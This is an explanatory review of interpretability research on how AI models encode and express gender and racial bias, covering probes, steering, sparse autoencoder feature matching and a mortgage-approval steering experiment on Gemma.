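LALS stands for Latent Association Leaning Score. $v_t^\ell$ is the projected vector for token $t$ at layer $\ell$, $\mathcal{N}_k$ is the set of its $k$ nearest words, and $g_i$ is +1 for a female word and −1 for a male one. The researchers used $k=20$, so a token whose nearest words are 14 female and 6 male scores $(14-6)/20=0.4$. A picture's score is the average over the 5 per cent of its tokens with the strongest scores in either direction.

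They tested four open-weight models (Qwen2-VL-7B, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Mistral-7B and InternVL2.5-8B) on more than 800 AI-generated pictures covering 15 occupations. The pictures showed workers without visible faces or in obscuring gear, and a person checked each one and removed any with visible signs of gender.

Several checks suggest that the score picks up gender. Adding a man or a woman to an empty kitchen moved the score in the expected direction at the patches where the person stood, and ten pictures without people averaged almost exactly zero. Shuffling the male and female labels among the reference words reduced the signal by 98 per cent, so the signal depends on which words are male and which are female, not merely on how the words are spread out.

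They also trained a probe on 200 pictures of people whose gender was visible, and it was 97 per cent accurate at layer 4. On the ambiguous pictures, the probe's estimated probability that the person was female correlated with LALS at $r=0.52$, so each measure accounts for about 27 per cent of the variation in the other. The two methods partly measure different things. The probe learned from faces and bodies, which the ambiguous pictures hide, while LALS also reflects clothing and setting. A high LALS score therefore means that something in the picture, possibly scrubs or a classroom, is associated with women.

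Clothing colour alone could shift the score. In Qwen2-VL, giving a construction worker a pink hat cut the male signal by about half, and changing a nurse's scrubs from blue to pink more than doubled the female signal.

### What a forced guess measures

The two Qwen models and InternVL almost never mentioned gender when asked to describe what the person was doing. LLaVA sometimes did, usually describing the person as male. The researchers then asked each model to guess, in one word, whether the person was male or female. The table shows the percentage of "male" guesses for six of the occupations, alongside the percentage of US workers in each occupation who are women.

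| Occupation | Women in the job | Qwen2-VL | Qwen2.5-VL | LLaVA | InternVL2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firefighter | 5.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Pilot | 7.0 | 63 | 58 | 88 | 88 |
| Florist | 66.0 | 85 | 83 | 88 | 82 |
| Nurse | 87.3 | 33 | 35 | 58 | 47 |
| Hairdresser | 92.0 | 88 | 88 | 97 | 92 |
| Makeup artist | 98.0 | 12 | 20 | 40 | 12 |

The four models mostly defaulted to male. Makeup artist was the only one of the 15 occupations for which all four usually guessed female, although simple stereotyping would also predict female for hairdressers.

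These guesses don't test output parity, because the pictures show no gender that could be swapped and neither guess is correct. The question also rules out the neutral answer, which most of the models gave when it was allowed. If a model always gives its more likely answer, it will guess "male" 100 per cent of the time whether it leans that way slightly or overwhelmingly on every picture. A model could guess "male" for every hidden figure and still make identical hiring decisions for men and women.

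Marin-Llobet and colleagues use the forced guess as an experimental device, but their practical concern is companies that reuse a model's activations for image search or screening, where the model never writes an answer that alignment training could have made neutral. In a preliminary test with a small gallery, the nearest neighbours of pictures of florists and preschool teachers were mostly pictures of women. However, the women in the gallery were indoors and the men outdoors, so the pictures may have matched on setting rather than gender.

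For text models too, any gap between what a model encodes and what it expresses depends partly on which output the researcher chooses to measure. In *Redirected, Not Removed*, Kumar, Gupta and colleagues (2026) gave seven models seven kinds of task and counted how often the answers matched a stereotype. When GPT-5.4-mini had to choose between members of two groups, it refused 22.9 per cent of the time and gave the stereotyped answer the rest of the time. When it completed sentences instead, 57.4 per cent of its answers were stereotyped.

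### Male signal grows, female signal peaks and falls

Marin-Llobet and colleagues also tracked the score across the layers. For firefighters, construction workers and similar jobs, it leaned male from the start and usually became more male towards the end. For nurses and makeup artists, the female signal peaked about 70 to 80 per cent of the way through and then declined, but the score still leaned female at the last layer. Florists, preschool teachers and hairdressers had a weaker female signal in the middle layers, which fell sharply near the end and in several cases turned male. The models mostly guessed "male" for this last group, even though their middle layers leaned female. No occupation had a male internal lean but mostly female guesses.

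The same broad pattern appeared in all four models, although in LLaVA the late female signal shrank towards zero without turning male. In Qwen2-VL, the curves for real photographs resembled those for generated pictures. The match was close for construction workers ($r=0.90$) and weaker for nurses ($r=0.64$, which could be chance with only ten pictures).

The researchers describe the late layers as a filter that suppresses female signal, but a simpler explanation may be that these layers shift every picture towards the male words by the same amount. This would raise male scores and lower female scores without acting on female signal in particular. A shift would keep the gap between nurses and firefighters constant, whereas a filter would shrink it. The curves may also depend on the method of projecting visual tokens into word space, which the researchers have not yet varied.

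Instruction tuning, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, does not seem to cause the pattern. The base version of Qwen2-VL-7B, which had not received this training, showed a milder fall in female signal in the late layers. The pattern also does not appear when the model reads only the name of an occupation. When the model was given the text "nurse" or "florist" without a picture, the female signal grew in the late layers.

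To find out whether the middle-layer signal affects the guess, the researchers removed it. They calculated a gender direction $d$ from the model's word vectors and, at layer 16 of Qwen2-VL-7B-Instruct, deleted the part of every visual token that lay along it:

$$h\leftarrow h-(h\cdot d)\,d$$

The share of "female" guesses fell from 65 to 30 per cent for nurses, from 60 to 40 for preschool teachers, from 50 to 40 for librarians and from 45 to 30 for pilots. With 20 pictures per occupation, the change for librarians is two pictures, but all four changes go the same way. Guesses for firefighters stayed at 0 per cent female, so the male answer did not depend on this direction at this layer. These results fit a model that answers "male" unless there is evidence to the contrary.

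In the opposite experiment, adding a female direction to the middle layers raised the average share of "female" guesses across three occupations from about 22 to 100 per cent. A random vector of the same size had almost no effect. The signal the score detects therefore influences the forced guess in this model. Whether it would influence a hiring decision is untested.

### When a model represents race less

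In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) found a case where the problem was too little information about the attribute. They compared the base version of Llama 3 70B with its aligned version, which was trained further to follow instructions and avoid harmful answers. They used 9,232 prompts of two kinds. Explicit prompts asked how strongly the model agreed that, for example, "black" is related to "revolver" and "white" to "wallet". Implicit prompts asked the model to pair the same words itself.

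The base model gave biased answers to 49.6 per cent of the explicit prompts, and the aligned model to 8.1 per cent. But on the implicit prompts, the aligned model linked "black" with negative words, guilt or weapons 91.4 per cent of the time, compared with 64.1 per cent for the base model and 50 per cent for random pairing. With names such as DeShawn and Jake in place of "black" and "white", the aligned model's figure was 38.5 per cent, so a test that used only names would have missed the effect.

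"Black" and "white" can also be colours, and the researchers suspected that the aligned model was reading them that way. To check, they turned to the smaller Llama 3 8B. They recorded its activations at these two words in the original prompts, then patched them into a new prompt that asked whether a masked word referred to race or colour. For each layer they measured how much this changed the probability of each answer, and after averaging over the layers they computed a race-blind score:

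$$r_{\text{blind}}=\Delta P_{\text{color}}-\Delta P_{\text{race}}$$

A positive score means the patched activations push the answer towards colour. In the aligned model, implicit prompts scored 0.188, almost the same as the 0.189 for prompts that stated that the words were colours. Names scored −0.345, so the model could represent race when the text made it clear. The base model's scores were all close to zero, which suggests that it kept both meanings available.

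To test whether the missing representation of race caused the bias, the researchers took activations for "black" and "white" from the phrase "Race: black and white." and inserted them while the aligned 8B model processed the implicit prompts. Biased answers fell from 97.3 to 71.2 per cent. The insertion worked best in early layers and had little effect after layer 18.

Fine-tuning the model on 431 examples that treated the words as racial terms had a larger effect, reducing biased answers to 42.4 per cent. Biased answers to explicit prompts also fell, but some versions answered fewer questions. The fine-tuning result is weaker evidence about the mechanism, because some of the training examples discussed racial disparities and may have directly taught the model to avoid stereotypes.

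Sun and colleagues propose that representing race activates the model's safety training, which then suppresses the stereotype, but they did not observe this happening. They examined the internals of the aligned 8B model, which gave biased answers to 61.1 per cent of the explicit prompts, whereas the aligned 70B model rejected most explicit stereotypes. The 8B results show that adding race can reduce stereotyped pairings, but they don't explain why the larger model looked neutral when asked directly.

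The aligned model encoded less information about race, but its implicit answers were more stereotyped, so an auditor who counted less information as an improvement would have preferred the more stereotyped model. In the vision-language models, the middle layers held a female association that the models' guesses often did not reflect. The amount of information a model encodes about an attribute can therefore be a poor guide to its behavior, and an auditor who relies on it can either underestimate or overestimate how stereotyped the model's answers will be.

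### The same prompts, inside and out

Studies that compare internal bias with output bias often measure the two on different texts, so a weak relationship may reflect the choice of texts. In *Alignment Reduces Expressed but Not Encoded Gender Bias*, Bouchouchi, Laugel and colleagues (2026) measured both on the same neutral prompts, such as "My friend is a nurse". They tested Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Mistral-7B-Instruct and gemma-7b-it.

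They generated 60 continuations for each occupation and used a larger language model to label each one female, male or neutral. The expressed bias of occupation $e$ is

$$\mathrm{bias}(e)=\frac{n_F-n_M}{n_F+n_M+n_N}$$

where the three counts are the numbers of female, male and neutral continuations. For the encoded bias, they projected the activation at the last token of the prompt onto a gender direction. They checked the spread of these projections across occupations against the spread along 200 random directions. Diseases and months served as controls, and their spread was no greater than along a random direction.

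The two measures agreed closely in Llama. Occupations with female-leaning activations, such as nurse, also tended to have female continuations, while electrician leaned male on both measures. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on more than 12,000 examples intended to reduce gender bias. The expressed bias for electrician moved from −0.90 to −0.17. The spread between occupations in the model's activations also narrowed, but it remained wider than the spread along random directions. The fine-tuned model's encoded bias still ranked the occupations in much the same order as the original model's outputs had.

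The expressed bias returned when the researchers told the fine-tuned model to describe the person as people would have in the 1950s. This is weak evidence of hidden bias, because a model can know about the gender roles of the 1950s without applying them elsewhere. The bedtime stories are stronger evidence, because the fine-tuned model's stories about workers were about as gendered as before fine-tuning, even though the prompts didn't ask for stereotypes. But fine-tuning reduced the bias in short reading exercises for English learners, from 0.28 to 0.08 on a scale of how far occupations differ in gender.

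On the original prompts, deleting the gender direction from all layers lowered the same measure from 0.44 to 0.08, so the model appears to use this direction when it generates text. But the measure is low both for balanced text and for text that never mentions gender, so the deletion may have lowered it partly by making words such as "she" and "he" less likely for everyone.

### Encoded, used and used unequally

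Orgad and colleagues showed that a network can retain gender information even when its outputs look less biased, and that a new final layer can use that information again. For each occupation, they measured the gap between women and men in how often the network identified the occupation correctly, then correlated these gaps with the share of women in the occupation. The correlation was 0.76 after ordinary training and 0.32 after training with equal numbers of women and men. When they retrained only the final layer of the second network on the original, unbalanced data, the correlation rose to 0.70.

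Information can also be present in a model's activations for reasons unrelated to its task. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another, using only sentences in the past tense. Tense could not help with this task, but a probe still recovered it from one network's activations with 82.8 per cent accuracy, compared with 82.9 per cent when the training sentences had mixed tenses. Much of the information came from the word vectors that the networks started with. A lending model could likewise encode gender for reasons unrelated to lending. Researchers can guard against some false readings with control tests, such as tests on models whose bias they already know.

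The sign-off names in Van Koevering and Field's study may be information that a model encodes but does not use. The names had no detectable effect on the length, complexity or style of the replies, whereas the hedged requests drew plainer and less formal ones. But the replies in the name experiment apparently came from GPT-4 and the probe results from Llama, so these results don't show that either model both encodes the name's gender and ignores it. Even neurons that respond strongly to race may not cause biased behaviour. In *Tracing the Latent Threads* (2026), biased behaviour persisted after the researchers reversed the sign of highly active neurons associated with race and ethnicity.

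Nor does use imply unequal use. Suppose a projection $s$ is +1 for every woman and −1 for every man, so that a probe is always right, and a later layer adds

$$a\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s)+b\,\mathrm{ReLU}(-s)$$

to the score. Women gain $a$ points and men gain $b$. If both are zero, the model ignores the attribute. If both are 2, it uses the attribute but gives each group the same amount. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ is 3, men gain two points more than women. As with the balanced and lopsided networks in the previous section, a probe cannot tell these cases apart.

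*Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes a property from the activations, rather than only reading it, and measures the effect on the model's task. Here, setting $s$ to zero would leave the score unchanged in the first case, lower it by two points for everyone in the second, and lower it by one point for women and three for men in the third.

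## Looking for matched features with sparse autoencoders and neurons

A probe or a gender direction reduces an attribute to one or two numbers, so an auditor can't use it to tell whether a model has a separate feature for each group. To find out, the auditor has to break the activations into features and check whether the swap exchanges them. Individual neurons could serve as the features, but many researchers believe that networks represent more concepts than they have neurons by spreading each concept over several neurons. These researchers use sparse autoencoders to separate the concepts.

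### How a sparse autoencoder works

A sparse autoencoder is a small second network that learns to rewrite a model's activations as a sum of a few features. The model itself stays fixed. For an activation $h$, the autoencoder computes

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e h+b_e),\qquad \hat{h}=W_d z+b_d$$

Each entry of $z$ is the strength of one feature, and the matching column of $W_d$ is the direction that this feature adds to the activation. The full set of directions is the dictionary, which usually has far more entries than the activation has coordinates. With the directions scaled to length 1, a common version of the training minimises

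$$\lVert h-\hat{h}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i z_i$$

The first part penalises poor reconstruction and the second penalises every active feature, so most features are zero on any given token. Researchers don't specify the concepts in advance. They work out what a feature represents after training, mostly from the texts that activate it most strongly.

Because ReLU removes negative values, a feature in a ReLU sparse autoencoder can only add its direction. Zhu, Khalili and Zhu (2025), in *AbsTopK*, point out that such an autoencoder needs a separate feature for each end of a male–female axis, or it loses one end. Their alternative keeps the strongest values, positive or negative. In sentences that differed by one word, one of its features was positive for "man" and negative for "woman".

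For the same model, a gender swap could exchange two features in an ordinary dictionary, which doesn't allow negative feature values, and reverse the sign of a single feature in one that allows them. An auditor should count both as a match. Finding a "male" and a "female" feature in an ordinary dictionary is also weak evidence that the model has two separate mechanisms, since the ban on negative values may have split one axis in two.

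### Feature families in rotated images

Researchers have looked for matched features mostly in image models, where the natural swap is a rotation. Some of these models contain a family of curve detectors, each tuned to a different angle. As a picture rotates, one detector becomes less active and the next becomes more active. *Group Crosscoders for Mechanistic Analysis of Symmetry* (Gorton, 2024) automated the search for such families.

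Gorton used InceptionV1, an older image classifier, and made 32 versions of each photograph from 16 rotations and their mirror images. Call this set of changes $G$. If $a(I)$ stands for the activations at one point of picture $I$, the group crosscoder works with

$$x_0=a(I),\qquad x=[\,a(gI):g\in G\,]$$

where $x$ joins the activations for all 32 versions end to end, following the same point of the picture as it moves. The crosscoder computes feature strengths from the original picture alone, $f=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_e x_0+b_e)$, but has to predict the activations for every version, $\hat{x}=W_d f+b_d$. Its loss is the average over the data $X$:

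$$\mathcal{L}=\frac{1}{|X|}\sum_{x\in X}\lVert x-\hat{x}\rVert^2+\lambda\sum_i f_i\,\lVert W_{d,i}\rVert$$

Each feature's dictionary vector $W_{d,i}$ therefore has 32 blocks, one for each version of the picture. Rotating a feature means shifting its blocks round by one or more places. To decide whether features $i$ and $j$ belong to the same family, Gorton tries all 32 rearrangements and keeps the best match:

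$$S_{ij}=\max_{g\in G}\cos\big(W_{d,i},\,g(W_{d,j})\big)$$

Grouping the features by this score produced clusters that largely agreed with families researchers had described by hand, including a family of divots and corners. An ordinary sparse autoencoder trained on the same layer separated the families less clearly. Comparing the blocks within one feature also shows the feature's own symmetry. The blocks of a curve detector match again only after a full turn, while those of a line detector match after half a turn, because a line looks the same upside down.

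For an attribute with two values, each dictionary vector would have two blocks, one for the original text and one for the swapped text. The similarity score could be misleading here. Suppose a model adds a vector $d$ to its activations after a woman's name and nothing after a man's. A crosscoder trained on both versions could learn a feature $(d,0)$ for women's names and a feature $(0,d)$ for men's names, since swapping a man's name for a woman's would add $d$. Exchanging the blocks turns one feature into the other, so the score is the maximum of 1, even though the model adds $d$ only after women's names. The auditor would have to compare the first blocks, $d$ and $0$, to notice the asymmetry.

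Erdogan and Lucic (2025), in *Equivariant Sparse Autoencoders*, start from a different problem. An ordinary dictionary may need a separate feature for the same shape in every orientation, which inflates the number of features and makes them harder to find. Their autoencoder learns features that stay the same when the picture turns. Separately, they fit one matrix $M$ that describes how a turn changes the activations:

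$$h(gx)\approx M\,h(x)$$

They tested this on five image networks, with pictures of shapes, galaxies and blood cells. The matrix explained between 88 and nearly 100 per cent of the variation in the activations for transformed pictures. This is less impressive for some networks than for others. In one transformer, assuming that the activations did not change explained 95 per cent of the variation. In a small convolutional network, the same assumption explained about 18 per cent, and the learned matrix explained 99. Probes for shapes and cell types were also more accurate with these features than with ordinary ones, even where the autoencoder reconstructed the activations less accurately. Unlike a group crosscoder's dictionary, theirs does not grow with the number of versions.

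$M$ could fit well even if a model treats two groups differently, because the matrix can rescale features as well as swap them. For example, it might double a feature's strength when mapping from women to men and halve it when mapping back, so swapping twice would still restore the original. Training the features to be the same for both groups would also hide the differences an auditor wants to find.

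### A proposal for paired texts

No published study appears to have run either method on texts that differ only in gender or race. The procedure below is a proposal that combines steps researchers have tried elsewhere. Gorton describes using a similar approach before crosscoders existed, recording how strongly each feature of an ordinary sparse autoencoder activated on every version of every picture. Gorton did not publish the results and warns that the records become very long, but this is less of a problem with only two versions of each text.

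The auditor first needs pairs of texts made by a swap that restores the original when applied again. *Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (2026) provides one that exchanges pairs of words such as "mother" and "father" or "black" and "white". It chooses between "his" and "him" from the neighbouring words, which a fixed permutation of the vocabulary cannot do. It also leaves quotations and phrases such as "White House" and "white wine" unchanged. However, it does not change names or indirect cues, and it swaps the words for everyone in the text, not just the applicant.

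Next, the auditor runs both versions through the model and the sparse autoencoder, and records each feature's highest value in each text. Taking the highest value avoids having to align the two texts word by word, since one name may take up more tokens than another. Two features are partners if one responds to the original texts as the other responds to the swapped ones:

$$s_{ij}=\frac{\mathbb{E}[z_i(x)\,z_j(gx)]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}[z_i(x)^2]\;\mathbb{E}[z_j(gx)^2]}}$$

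This measure adapts one that *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (Suvorikova, Latypov and colleagues, 2026) uses to compare two dictionaries on the same text. It is 1 if the two features' strengths always rise and fall in proportion, and 0 if the features are never active on the same pair of texts. Comparing the features' directions would not work here, because a feature for women's names and one for men's names should point in different directions.

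The auditor then has to use the scores to pair features. *Semantic Convergence* (2025) describes two ways of doing this when comparing dictionaries from different models. One repeatedly takes the best remaining pair and uses each feature only once, while the other lets several features share a partner. Exchange requires one-to-one matching, but that gives nearly every feature a partner, however poor. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that two matching methods can agree on a partner that is only moderately similar. The auditor therefore also needs to set a minimum score before looking at the results.

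Three results are worth reporting:

- **The share matched.** Most features in a large dictionary have nothing to do with gender and are their own partners, so the share over the whole dictionary would be close to 100 per cent for almost any model. The auditor should count only features that change under the swap.
- **The gap in strength.** The score $s_{ij}$ ignores overall scale. If a feature averages 4.0 on texts about women and its partner averages 3.0 on the same texts about men, the gap is 25 per cent.
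- **The features without a partner.** These should come with their strengths, since one strong unmatched feature may matter more than fifty faint ones.

The auditor would have to test causal symmetry separately by removing the paired features, since even a perfect result from matching would not establish it. The procedure also needs a baseline, such as swapping one woman's name for another, to show how many features change or lose their match for reasons unrelated to gender.

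The method for choosing the features that "change under the swap" also affects the result. In *Rethinking Sparse Autoencoders*, Bărbălau, Păduraru and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of picking gender features in CLIP, a model that links images and text, and then removed the direction those features defined. On photographs of celebrities, ranking features by how differently they responded to men and women left less gender bias than ranking them by their weight in a probe. *Model-Agnostic Gender Bias Control for Text-to-Image Generation via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) avoids matching altogether by averaging the features separately over biographies of men and of women in each profession and subtracting one average from the other. The difference shows which features rise and which fall, but not which rising feature replaces which falling one.

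### Race neurons in three models

The closest evidence on neurons comes from *Tracing the Latent Threads*, which examined Qwen2.5-7B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. The researchers trained a probe to identify from the models' activations whether a machine-generated toxic statement was about Asian, Black, Latino or Native American people, and it was right 75 to 78 per cent of the time. They then searched the last four feedforward layers for neurons whose output aligns with the probe's direction for a group. They kept only neurons that promote words clearly fitting the group, such as "Hispanic" and "Mexican" for Latino people.

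If the groups had matching neurons, each group's neurons should respond to text about that group, and by similar amounts. The results were uneven. Latino neurons had an average activation of 0.83 on text about Latino people in Llama and 0.71 in Qwen. Asian and Native American neurons were less selective, and in several models their average activation on text about their own group was close to zero or negative. For Mistral, the researchers list three neurons for Black people, one for Asian people and none for Latino people.

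Some of this unevenness may come from how the researchers chose the neurons. They selected neurons by what those neurons write into the residual stream, then measured what they respond to, and the two can differ. The statements about each group also differed in content, and none were about White people, so this was not an attribute swap.

The researchers also compared direct and indirect mentions of race in sentences from clinical notes about White, Black and Asian patients. Direct mentions state the race, as in "AA female" (AA means African American). Indirect mentions refer to a language or country, as when a patient needed a Spanish interpreter. Probes for direct mentions pointed towards words such as "Asian" and "African". Probes for indirect mentions pointed towards places, with Haiti and the Caribbean for Black patients and Russia for White patients, because Russian was the most common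 language among the White patients in these notes. Direct and indirect mentions shared some neurons but not all. An audit that changes a stated race may therefore find different matched features from one that changes a name or language, even in the same model.

The researchers also asked the models to guess a patient's race from indirect cues alone. Llama labelled 395 of 537 White patients as Asian. To test whether the neurons caused such errors, the researchers made the neurons' activations negative and five times as large, so that each neuron subtracted what it would normally add. Flipping the neurons for direct mentions removed the most common wrong label in all three models. On the misclassified notes, Qwen then answered correctly every time, Llama about 80 per cent of the time and Mistral 75 per cent, although Qwen and Mistral had made their main error only 27 and 16 times. Flipping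 the neurons for indirect mentions removed fewer of the errors. With a factor of 20 instead of five, Qwen failed to give a valid answer 63 per cent of the time.

The corrections are less informative than they look. The researchers had picked neurons that promote words such as "Asian", so flipping them makes the answer "Asian" less likely whatever the note contains. That would correct the answer for a White patient mislabelled as Asian even if the model read the note no better. The comparison between the two sets of neurons is more useful. In Llama, the Asian neurons for indirect mentions were more active than those for direct mentions, but flipping them had less effect. An auditor who compared only how active paired neurons were could easily misjudge how much each one affects the answer.

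### Features for Black and White patients

Ahsan and Wallace (2025), in *Can SAEs reveal and mitigate racial biases of LLMs in healthcare?*, come closer to comparing a feature with its counterpart. They studied the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 2, using dictionaries of about 16,000 features. They trained a probe to predict whether a patient was Black or White from each feature's highest value in the patient's hospital discharge summary. Only 4.3 per cent of the summaries mentioned race.

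In both models, the most predictive feature responded to mentions of African-American identity. On its own, it ranked a randomly chosen Black patient above a randomly chosen White one 63 per cent of the time in the smaller model and 72 per cent in the larger. It also responded to conditions that are more common among Black patients, such as high blood pressure in pregnancy, and to cocaine use, gunshot wounds and incarceration.

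They then strengthened this feature while the models read 500 summaries of hospital stays and judged whether the patient was at risk of becoming belligerent. The share of "yes" answers rose by 51 percentage points in the smaller model and 80 in the larger. Strengthening a feature for White patients changed the share by −1 and +9 points, respectively. The White feature did work as a signal of race, since the models identified the patient as White in 80 and 100 per cent of their answers. None of the models' explanations for their answers cited race.

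This asymmetry is striking, but it doesn't show that matched features lack causal symmetry. Ahsan and Wallace did not test whether the two features replace each other when a patient's race is swapped. They also chose the steering strength using a score that rose with the number of "yes" answers and fell as the text became less fluent, which favours large effects. And if the models already treat patients as White when the notes don't mention race, strengthening the White feature would change little.

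The features mattered much less when Ahsan and Wallace ran an ordinary attribute swap, writing "African-American" or "white" into the same patient notes and measuring the difference between the "yes" and "no" logits. When the question was whether the patient was at risk of the conditions tested, both models leaned more towards "yes" for Black patients, with shifts of 0.15 to 0.51. When it was whether to give pain medication, the smaller model leaned towards "yes" for Black patients by 0.17 and the larger one for White patients by 0.20. Setting all the race-related features to zero, seven in the smaller model and nine in the larger, changed the logit difference by less than 3 per cent on every task. Removing one feature had a large effect in a simpler exercise, in which the smaller model generated patients with cocaine abuse. The share who were Black fell from 88 to 46 per cent.

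Ahsan and Wallace suggest that in realistic notes, race is spread out and mixed with clinical concepts. If so, an auditor could find a well-matched pair of race features that carry little of race's effect on the decision. They also found that published feature labels can be wrong for medical text. One feature labelled "vehicle maintenance and repairs" responded to heart-valve replacements, so pairing features by their labels would be risky.

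### When the dictionary is to blame for a missing partner

A feature may lack a partner because the model is asymmetric, but the sparse autoencoder can also cause this by splitting features unevenly. Suppose it learns one feature for women's names and splits men's names among four features, each with a quarter of the activity (measured by squared strength). Suvorikova and colleagues show that the similarity between a whole feature and one of its parts is the square root of the part's share, here $\sqrt{1/4}=0.5$. An auditor who requires a similarity of at least 0.7 would report that the feature for women's names has no counterpart. The method used by Suvorikova and colleagues allows for such splits by spreading each feature's activity over several partners.

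Features can also merge. A dictionary might have a general feature for men's names that doesn't activate on Muslim men's names, because a more specific feature represents both the gender and the religion. The general feature would then match its female counterpart on some names but not others.

The autoencoder may also leave out features for groups that rarely appear in text, even if the model has them. The training loss is an average over tokens, so a feature that is active once in a million tokens reduces the loss about a thousandth as much as an equally strong one that is active once in a thousand. But the model was also trained on less text about these groups and may never have learned the feature, in which case the asymmetry is in the model. An auditor cannot tell these cases apart from the dictionary alone.

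Dictionary size also affects how many features a sparse autoencoder recovers. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) tested sparse autoencoders on artificial data made from 256 known features, and none of 200 training runs recovered them all. With other settings fixed, doubling the dictionary from 256 to 512 entries raised the share recovered from 0.1 to 3.6 per cent. The data were artificial and the criterion for recovery was strict, but the missed features were all present in the data.

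*Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds* (Li, 2026) gives an idea of how often partners go missing even when the model has not changed. Li trained several sparse autoencoders on the same layer of the same image model, varying only the random starting point, and matched their features one to one. Li then removed a feature and, separately, its match, and compared the effects on the model's output. A pair passed if the difference between the two effects was at most half the size of the first effect. Between 12 and 70 per cent of pairs passed, depending on the model, layer and dictionary size. No pairs passed when Li shuffled the matches, so the matching does find real counterparts, but it misses or misjudges many. An auditor should therefore repeat the search with several dictionaries and treat a partner as missing only if none of them contains it.

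Even that may not be enough if the attribute is spread over too many features to stand out in any of them. *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026) gives this as one possible explanation for a mismatch in its results: it found no race features in a model, yet steering that model along a race direction changed its mortgage decisions.

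## Steering in both directions: the mortgage experiment

The mortgage experiment in *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* combines an attribute swap with steering in both directions. Jagdish Tripathy and Marcus Buckmann of the Bank of England tested whether a model that makes equal decisions for two racial groups still holds racial information that could change those decisions, and whether that information affects both groups in the same way. Most of their results come from Gemma-3-12B-IT, a 48-layer open-weight model that Google trained to follow instructions.

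Earlier models showed racial bias even in their outputs. *Measuring and Mitigating Racial Bias in Large Language Model Mortgage Underwriting* (Bowen, Stein et al., 2024) varied race and credit score in real loan applications. The models recommended more denials and higher interest rates for Black applicants than for otherwise identical White applicants, and the gap was largest for low credit scores and risky loans.

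### Parity on 1,500 pairs

Tripathy and Buckmann generated 1,500 pairs of applications, each with a credit score band, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and US county. The two applications in a pair differed only in the name. One name came from a list of 15 associated with Black Americans, and the other from a list of 15 associated with White Americans. The researchers blocked every token except A (approve) and B (deny), so the model had to choose between them. The margin, $M=z_A-z_B$, is the difference between the two logits, and the model approves when $M$ is positive.

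Gemma approved 27.27 per cent of the applications with White-associated names and 27.13 per cent of those with Black-associated names. In the 22 pairs where its decisions differed, it approved only the White-name version 12 times and only the Black-name version 10 times. McNemar's test, which compares those two counts, gave p = 0.83. The average margins were also close.

A high p-value means that the test found no sign of a gap, not that the gap is zero. The same counts give a 95 per cent confidence interval:

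$$\frac{12-10}{1500}\;\pm\;1.96\times\frac{\sqrt{12+10-(12-10)^2/1500}}{1500}$$

The gap is 0.13 percentage points in favour of White-associated names, with an interval from −0.48 to +0.75. This rules out a large average gap, but the model could still turn away about seven more applicants in every thousand when the name is Black-associated, or about five more when it is White-associated.

The interval treats the pairs as independent, although they share 30 names, so it may be too narrow for names outside the two lists. It also gives little information about any one credit band, because each of the 20 bands has about 75 pairs, and one changed decision moves the gap within a band by 1.3 points.

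### How far apart the activations are

To measure the internal difference, Tripathy and Buckmann recorded the residual stream at the last token of each prompt, where the model is about to answer. For each layer $\ell$ they averaged the difference between the Black-name and White-name versions:

$$\mu_\ell=\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\big(h_\ell(x_i^{B})-h_\ell(x_i^{W})\big)$$

The length of this vector grew from near 0 in the first layer to about 1,200 in the second-to-last layer, then fell to about 8 in the last. They conclude that the model amplifies the racial signal through its layers and then suppresses it in a final safety step.

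Other measurements in the study make the amplification look much smaller. The vector was about 1 per cent of the size of the activations at both layer 24 and layer 46, so between those layers the difference grew roughly in proportion to the activations.

The fall in the last layer may also come from how the activations were recorded. Tripathy and Buckmann ran the model with Hugging Face's Transformers library, which by default records the last vector after the model's final normalisation. Normalisation rescales the vector and could shrink the difference without removing any information about race. Paired activations pointed in nearly the same direction in every layer, but their similarity dipped somewhat in the last one. If that layer were erasing the difference between the names, the similarity should have risen.

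The length of a difference vector poorly predicts its influence. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared 50 behaviours and found no meaningful relationship between the size of the activation difference and how well steering worked.

### Pushing four groups of applications

To test whether the difference could affect decisions, Tripathy and Buckmann added multiples of it to the activations of individual applications:

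$$\tilde{h}_\ell=h_\ell+d\,\alpha\,\mu_\ell$$

Setting $d=+1$ pushes an application towards the Black mean, and $d=-1$ pushes it towards the White mean. The researchers set the multiplier $\alpha$ to 5, 10, 20, 25, 30, 35 and 40, and tried every second layer.

The mean difference is a sensible choice of vector. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, tested directions between a good probe and the mean difference in three models, including this version of Gemma. They set the strength of each direction so that all of them equally disturbed the models' predictions on unrelated text. For truthfulness, the best probe direction moved the models' preference for true answers 21 to 64 per cent as much as the mean difference did.

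Tripathy and Buckmann randomly chose 100 pairs for steering. Gemma had approved 32 of the White-name versions and 31 of the Black-name versions. The researchers then measured the flip rate, the share of decisions in a group that changed.

| Applications steered | Pushed towards | Flip counted | Result in Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| White-name approvals (32) | Black mean | Approve to deny | Nearly all flipped at layers 18 to 24 |
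| Black-name approvals (31) | White mean | Approve to deny | Few flips |
| White-name denials | Black mean | Deny to approve | Few flips |
| Black-name denials | White mean | Deny to approve | Few flips |

Nearly all of the White-name approvals flipped once the multiplier reached 40. Even the largest multiplier had little effect in early and late layers.

The groups are small, but the contrast between the two sets of approvals is too large to be chance. If all 32 White-name approvals flipped, an exact 95 per cent interval for the flip rate would run from 89 to 100 per cent. If none of the 31 Black-name approvals flipped, it would run from 0 to 11 per cent. These intervals apply to other applications of the same kind, but not to other names or prompt wordings.

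### Which groups should match?

Under this design, the model counts as symmetric if the two sets of approvals flip at similar rates and so do the two sets of denials. By this standard, almost any vector that raises or lowers approvals would look asymmetric.

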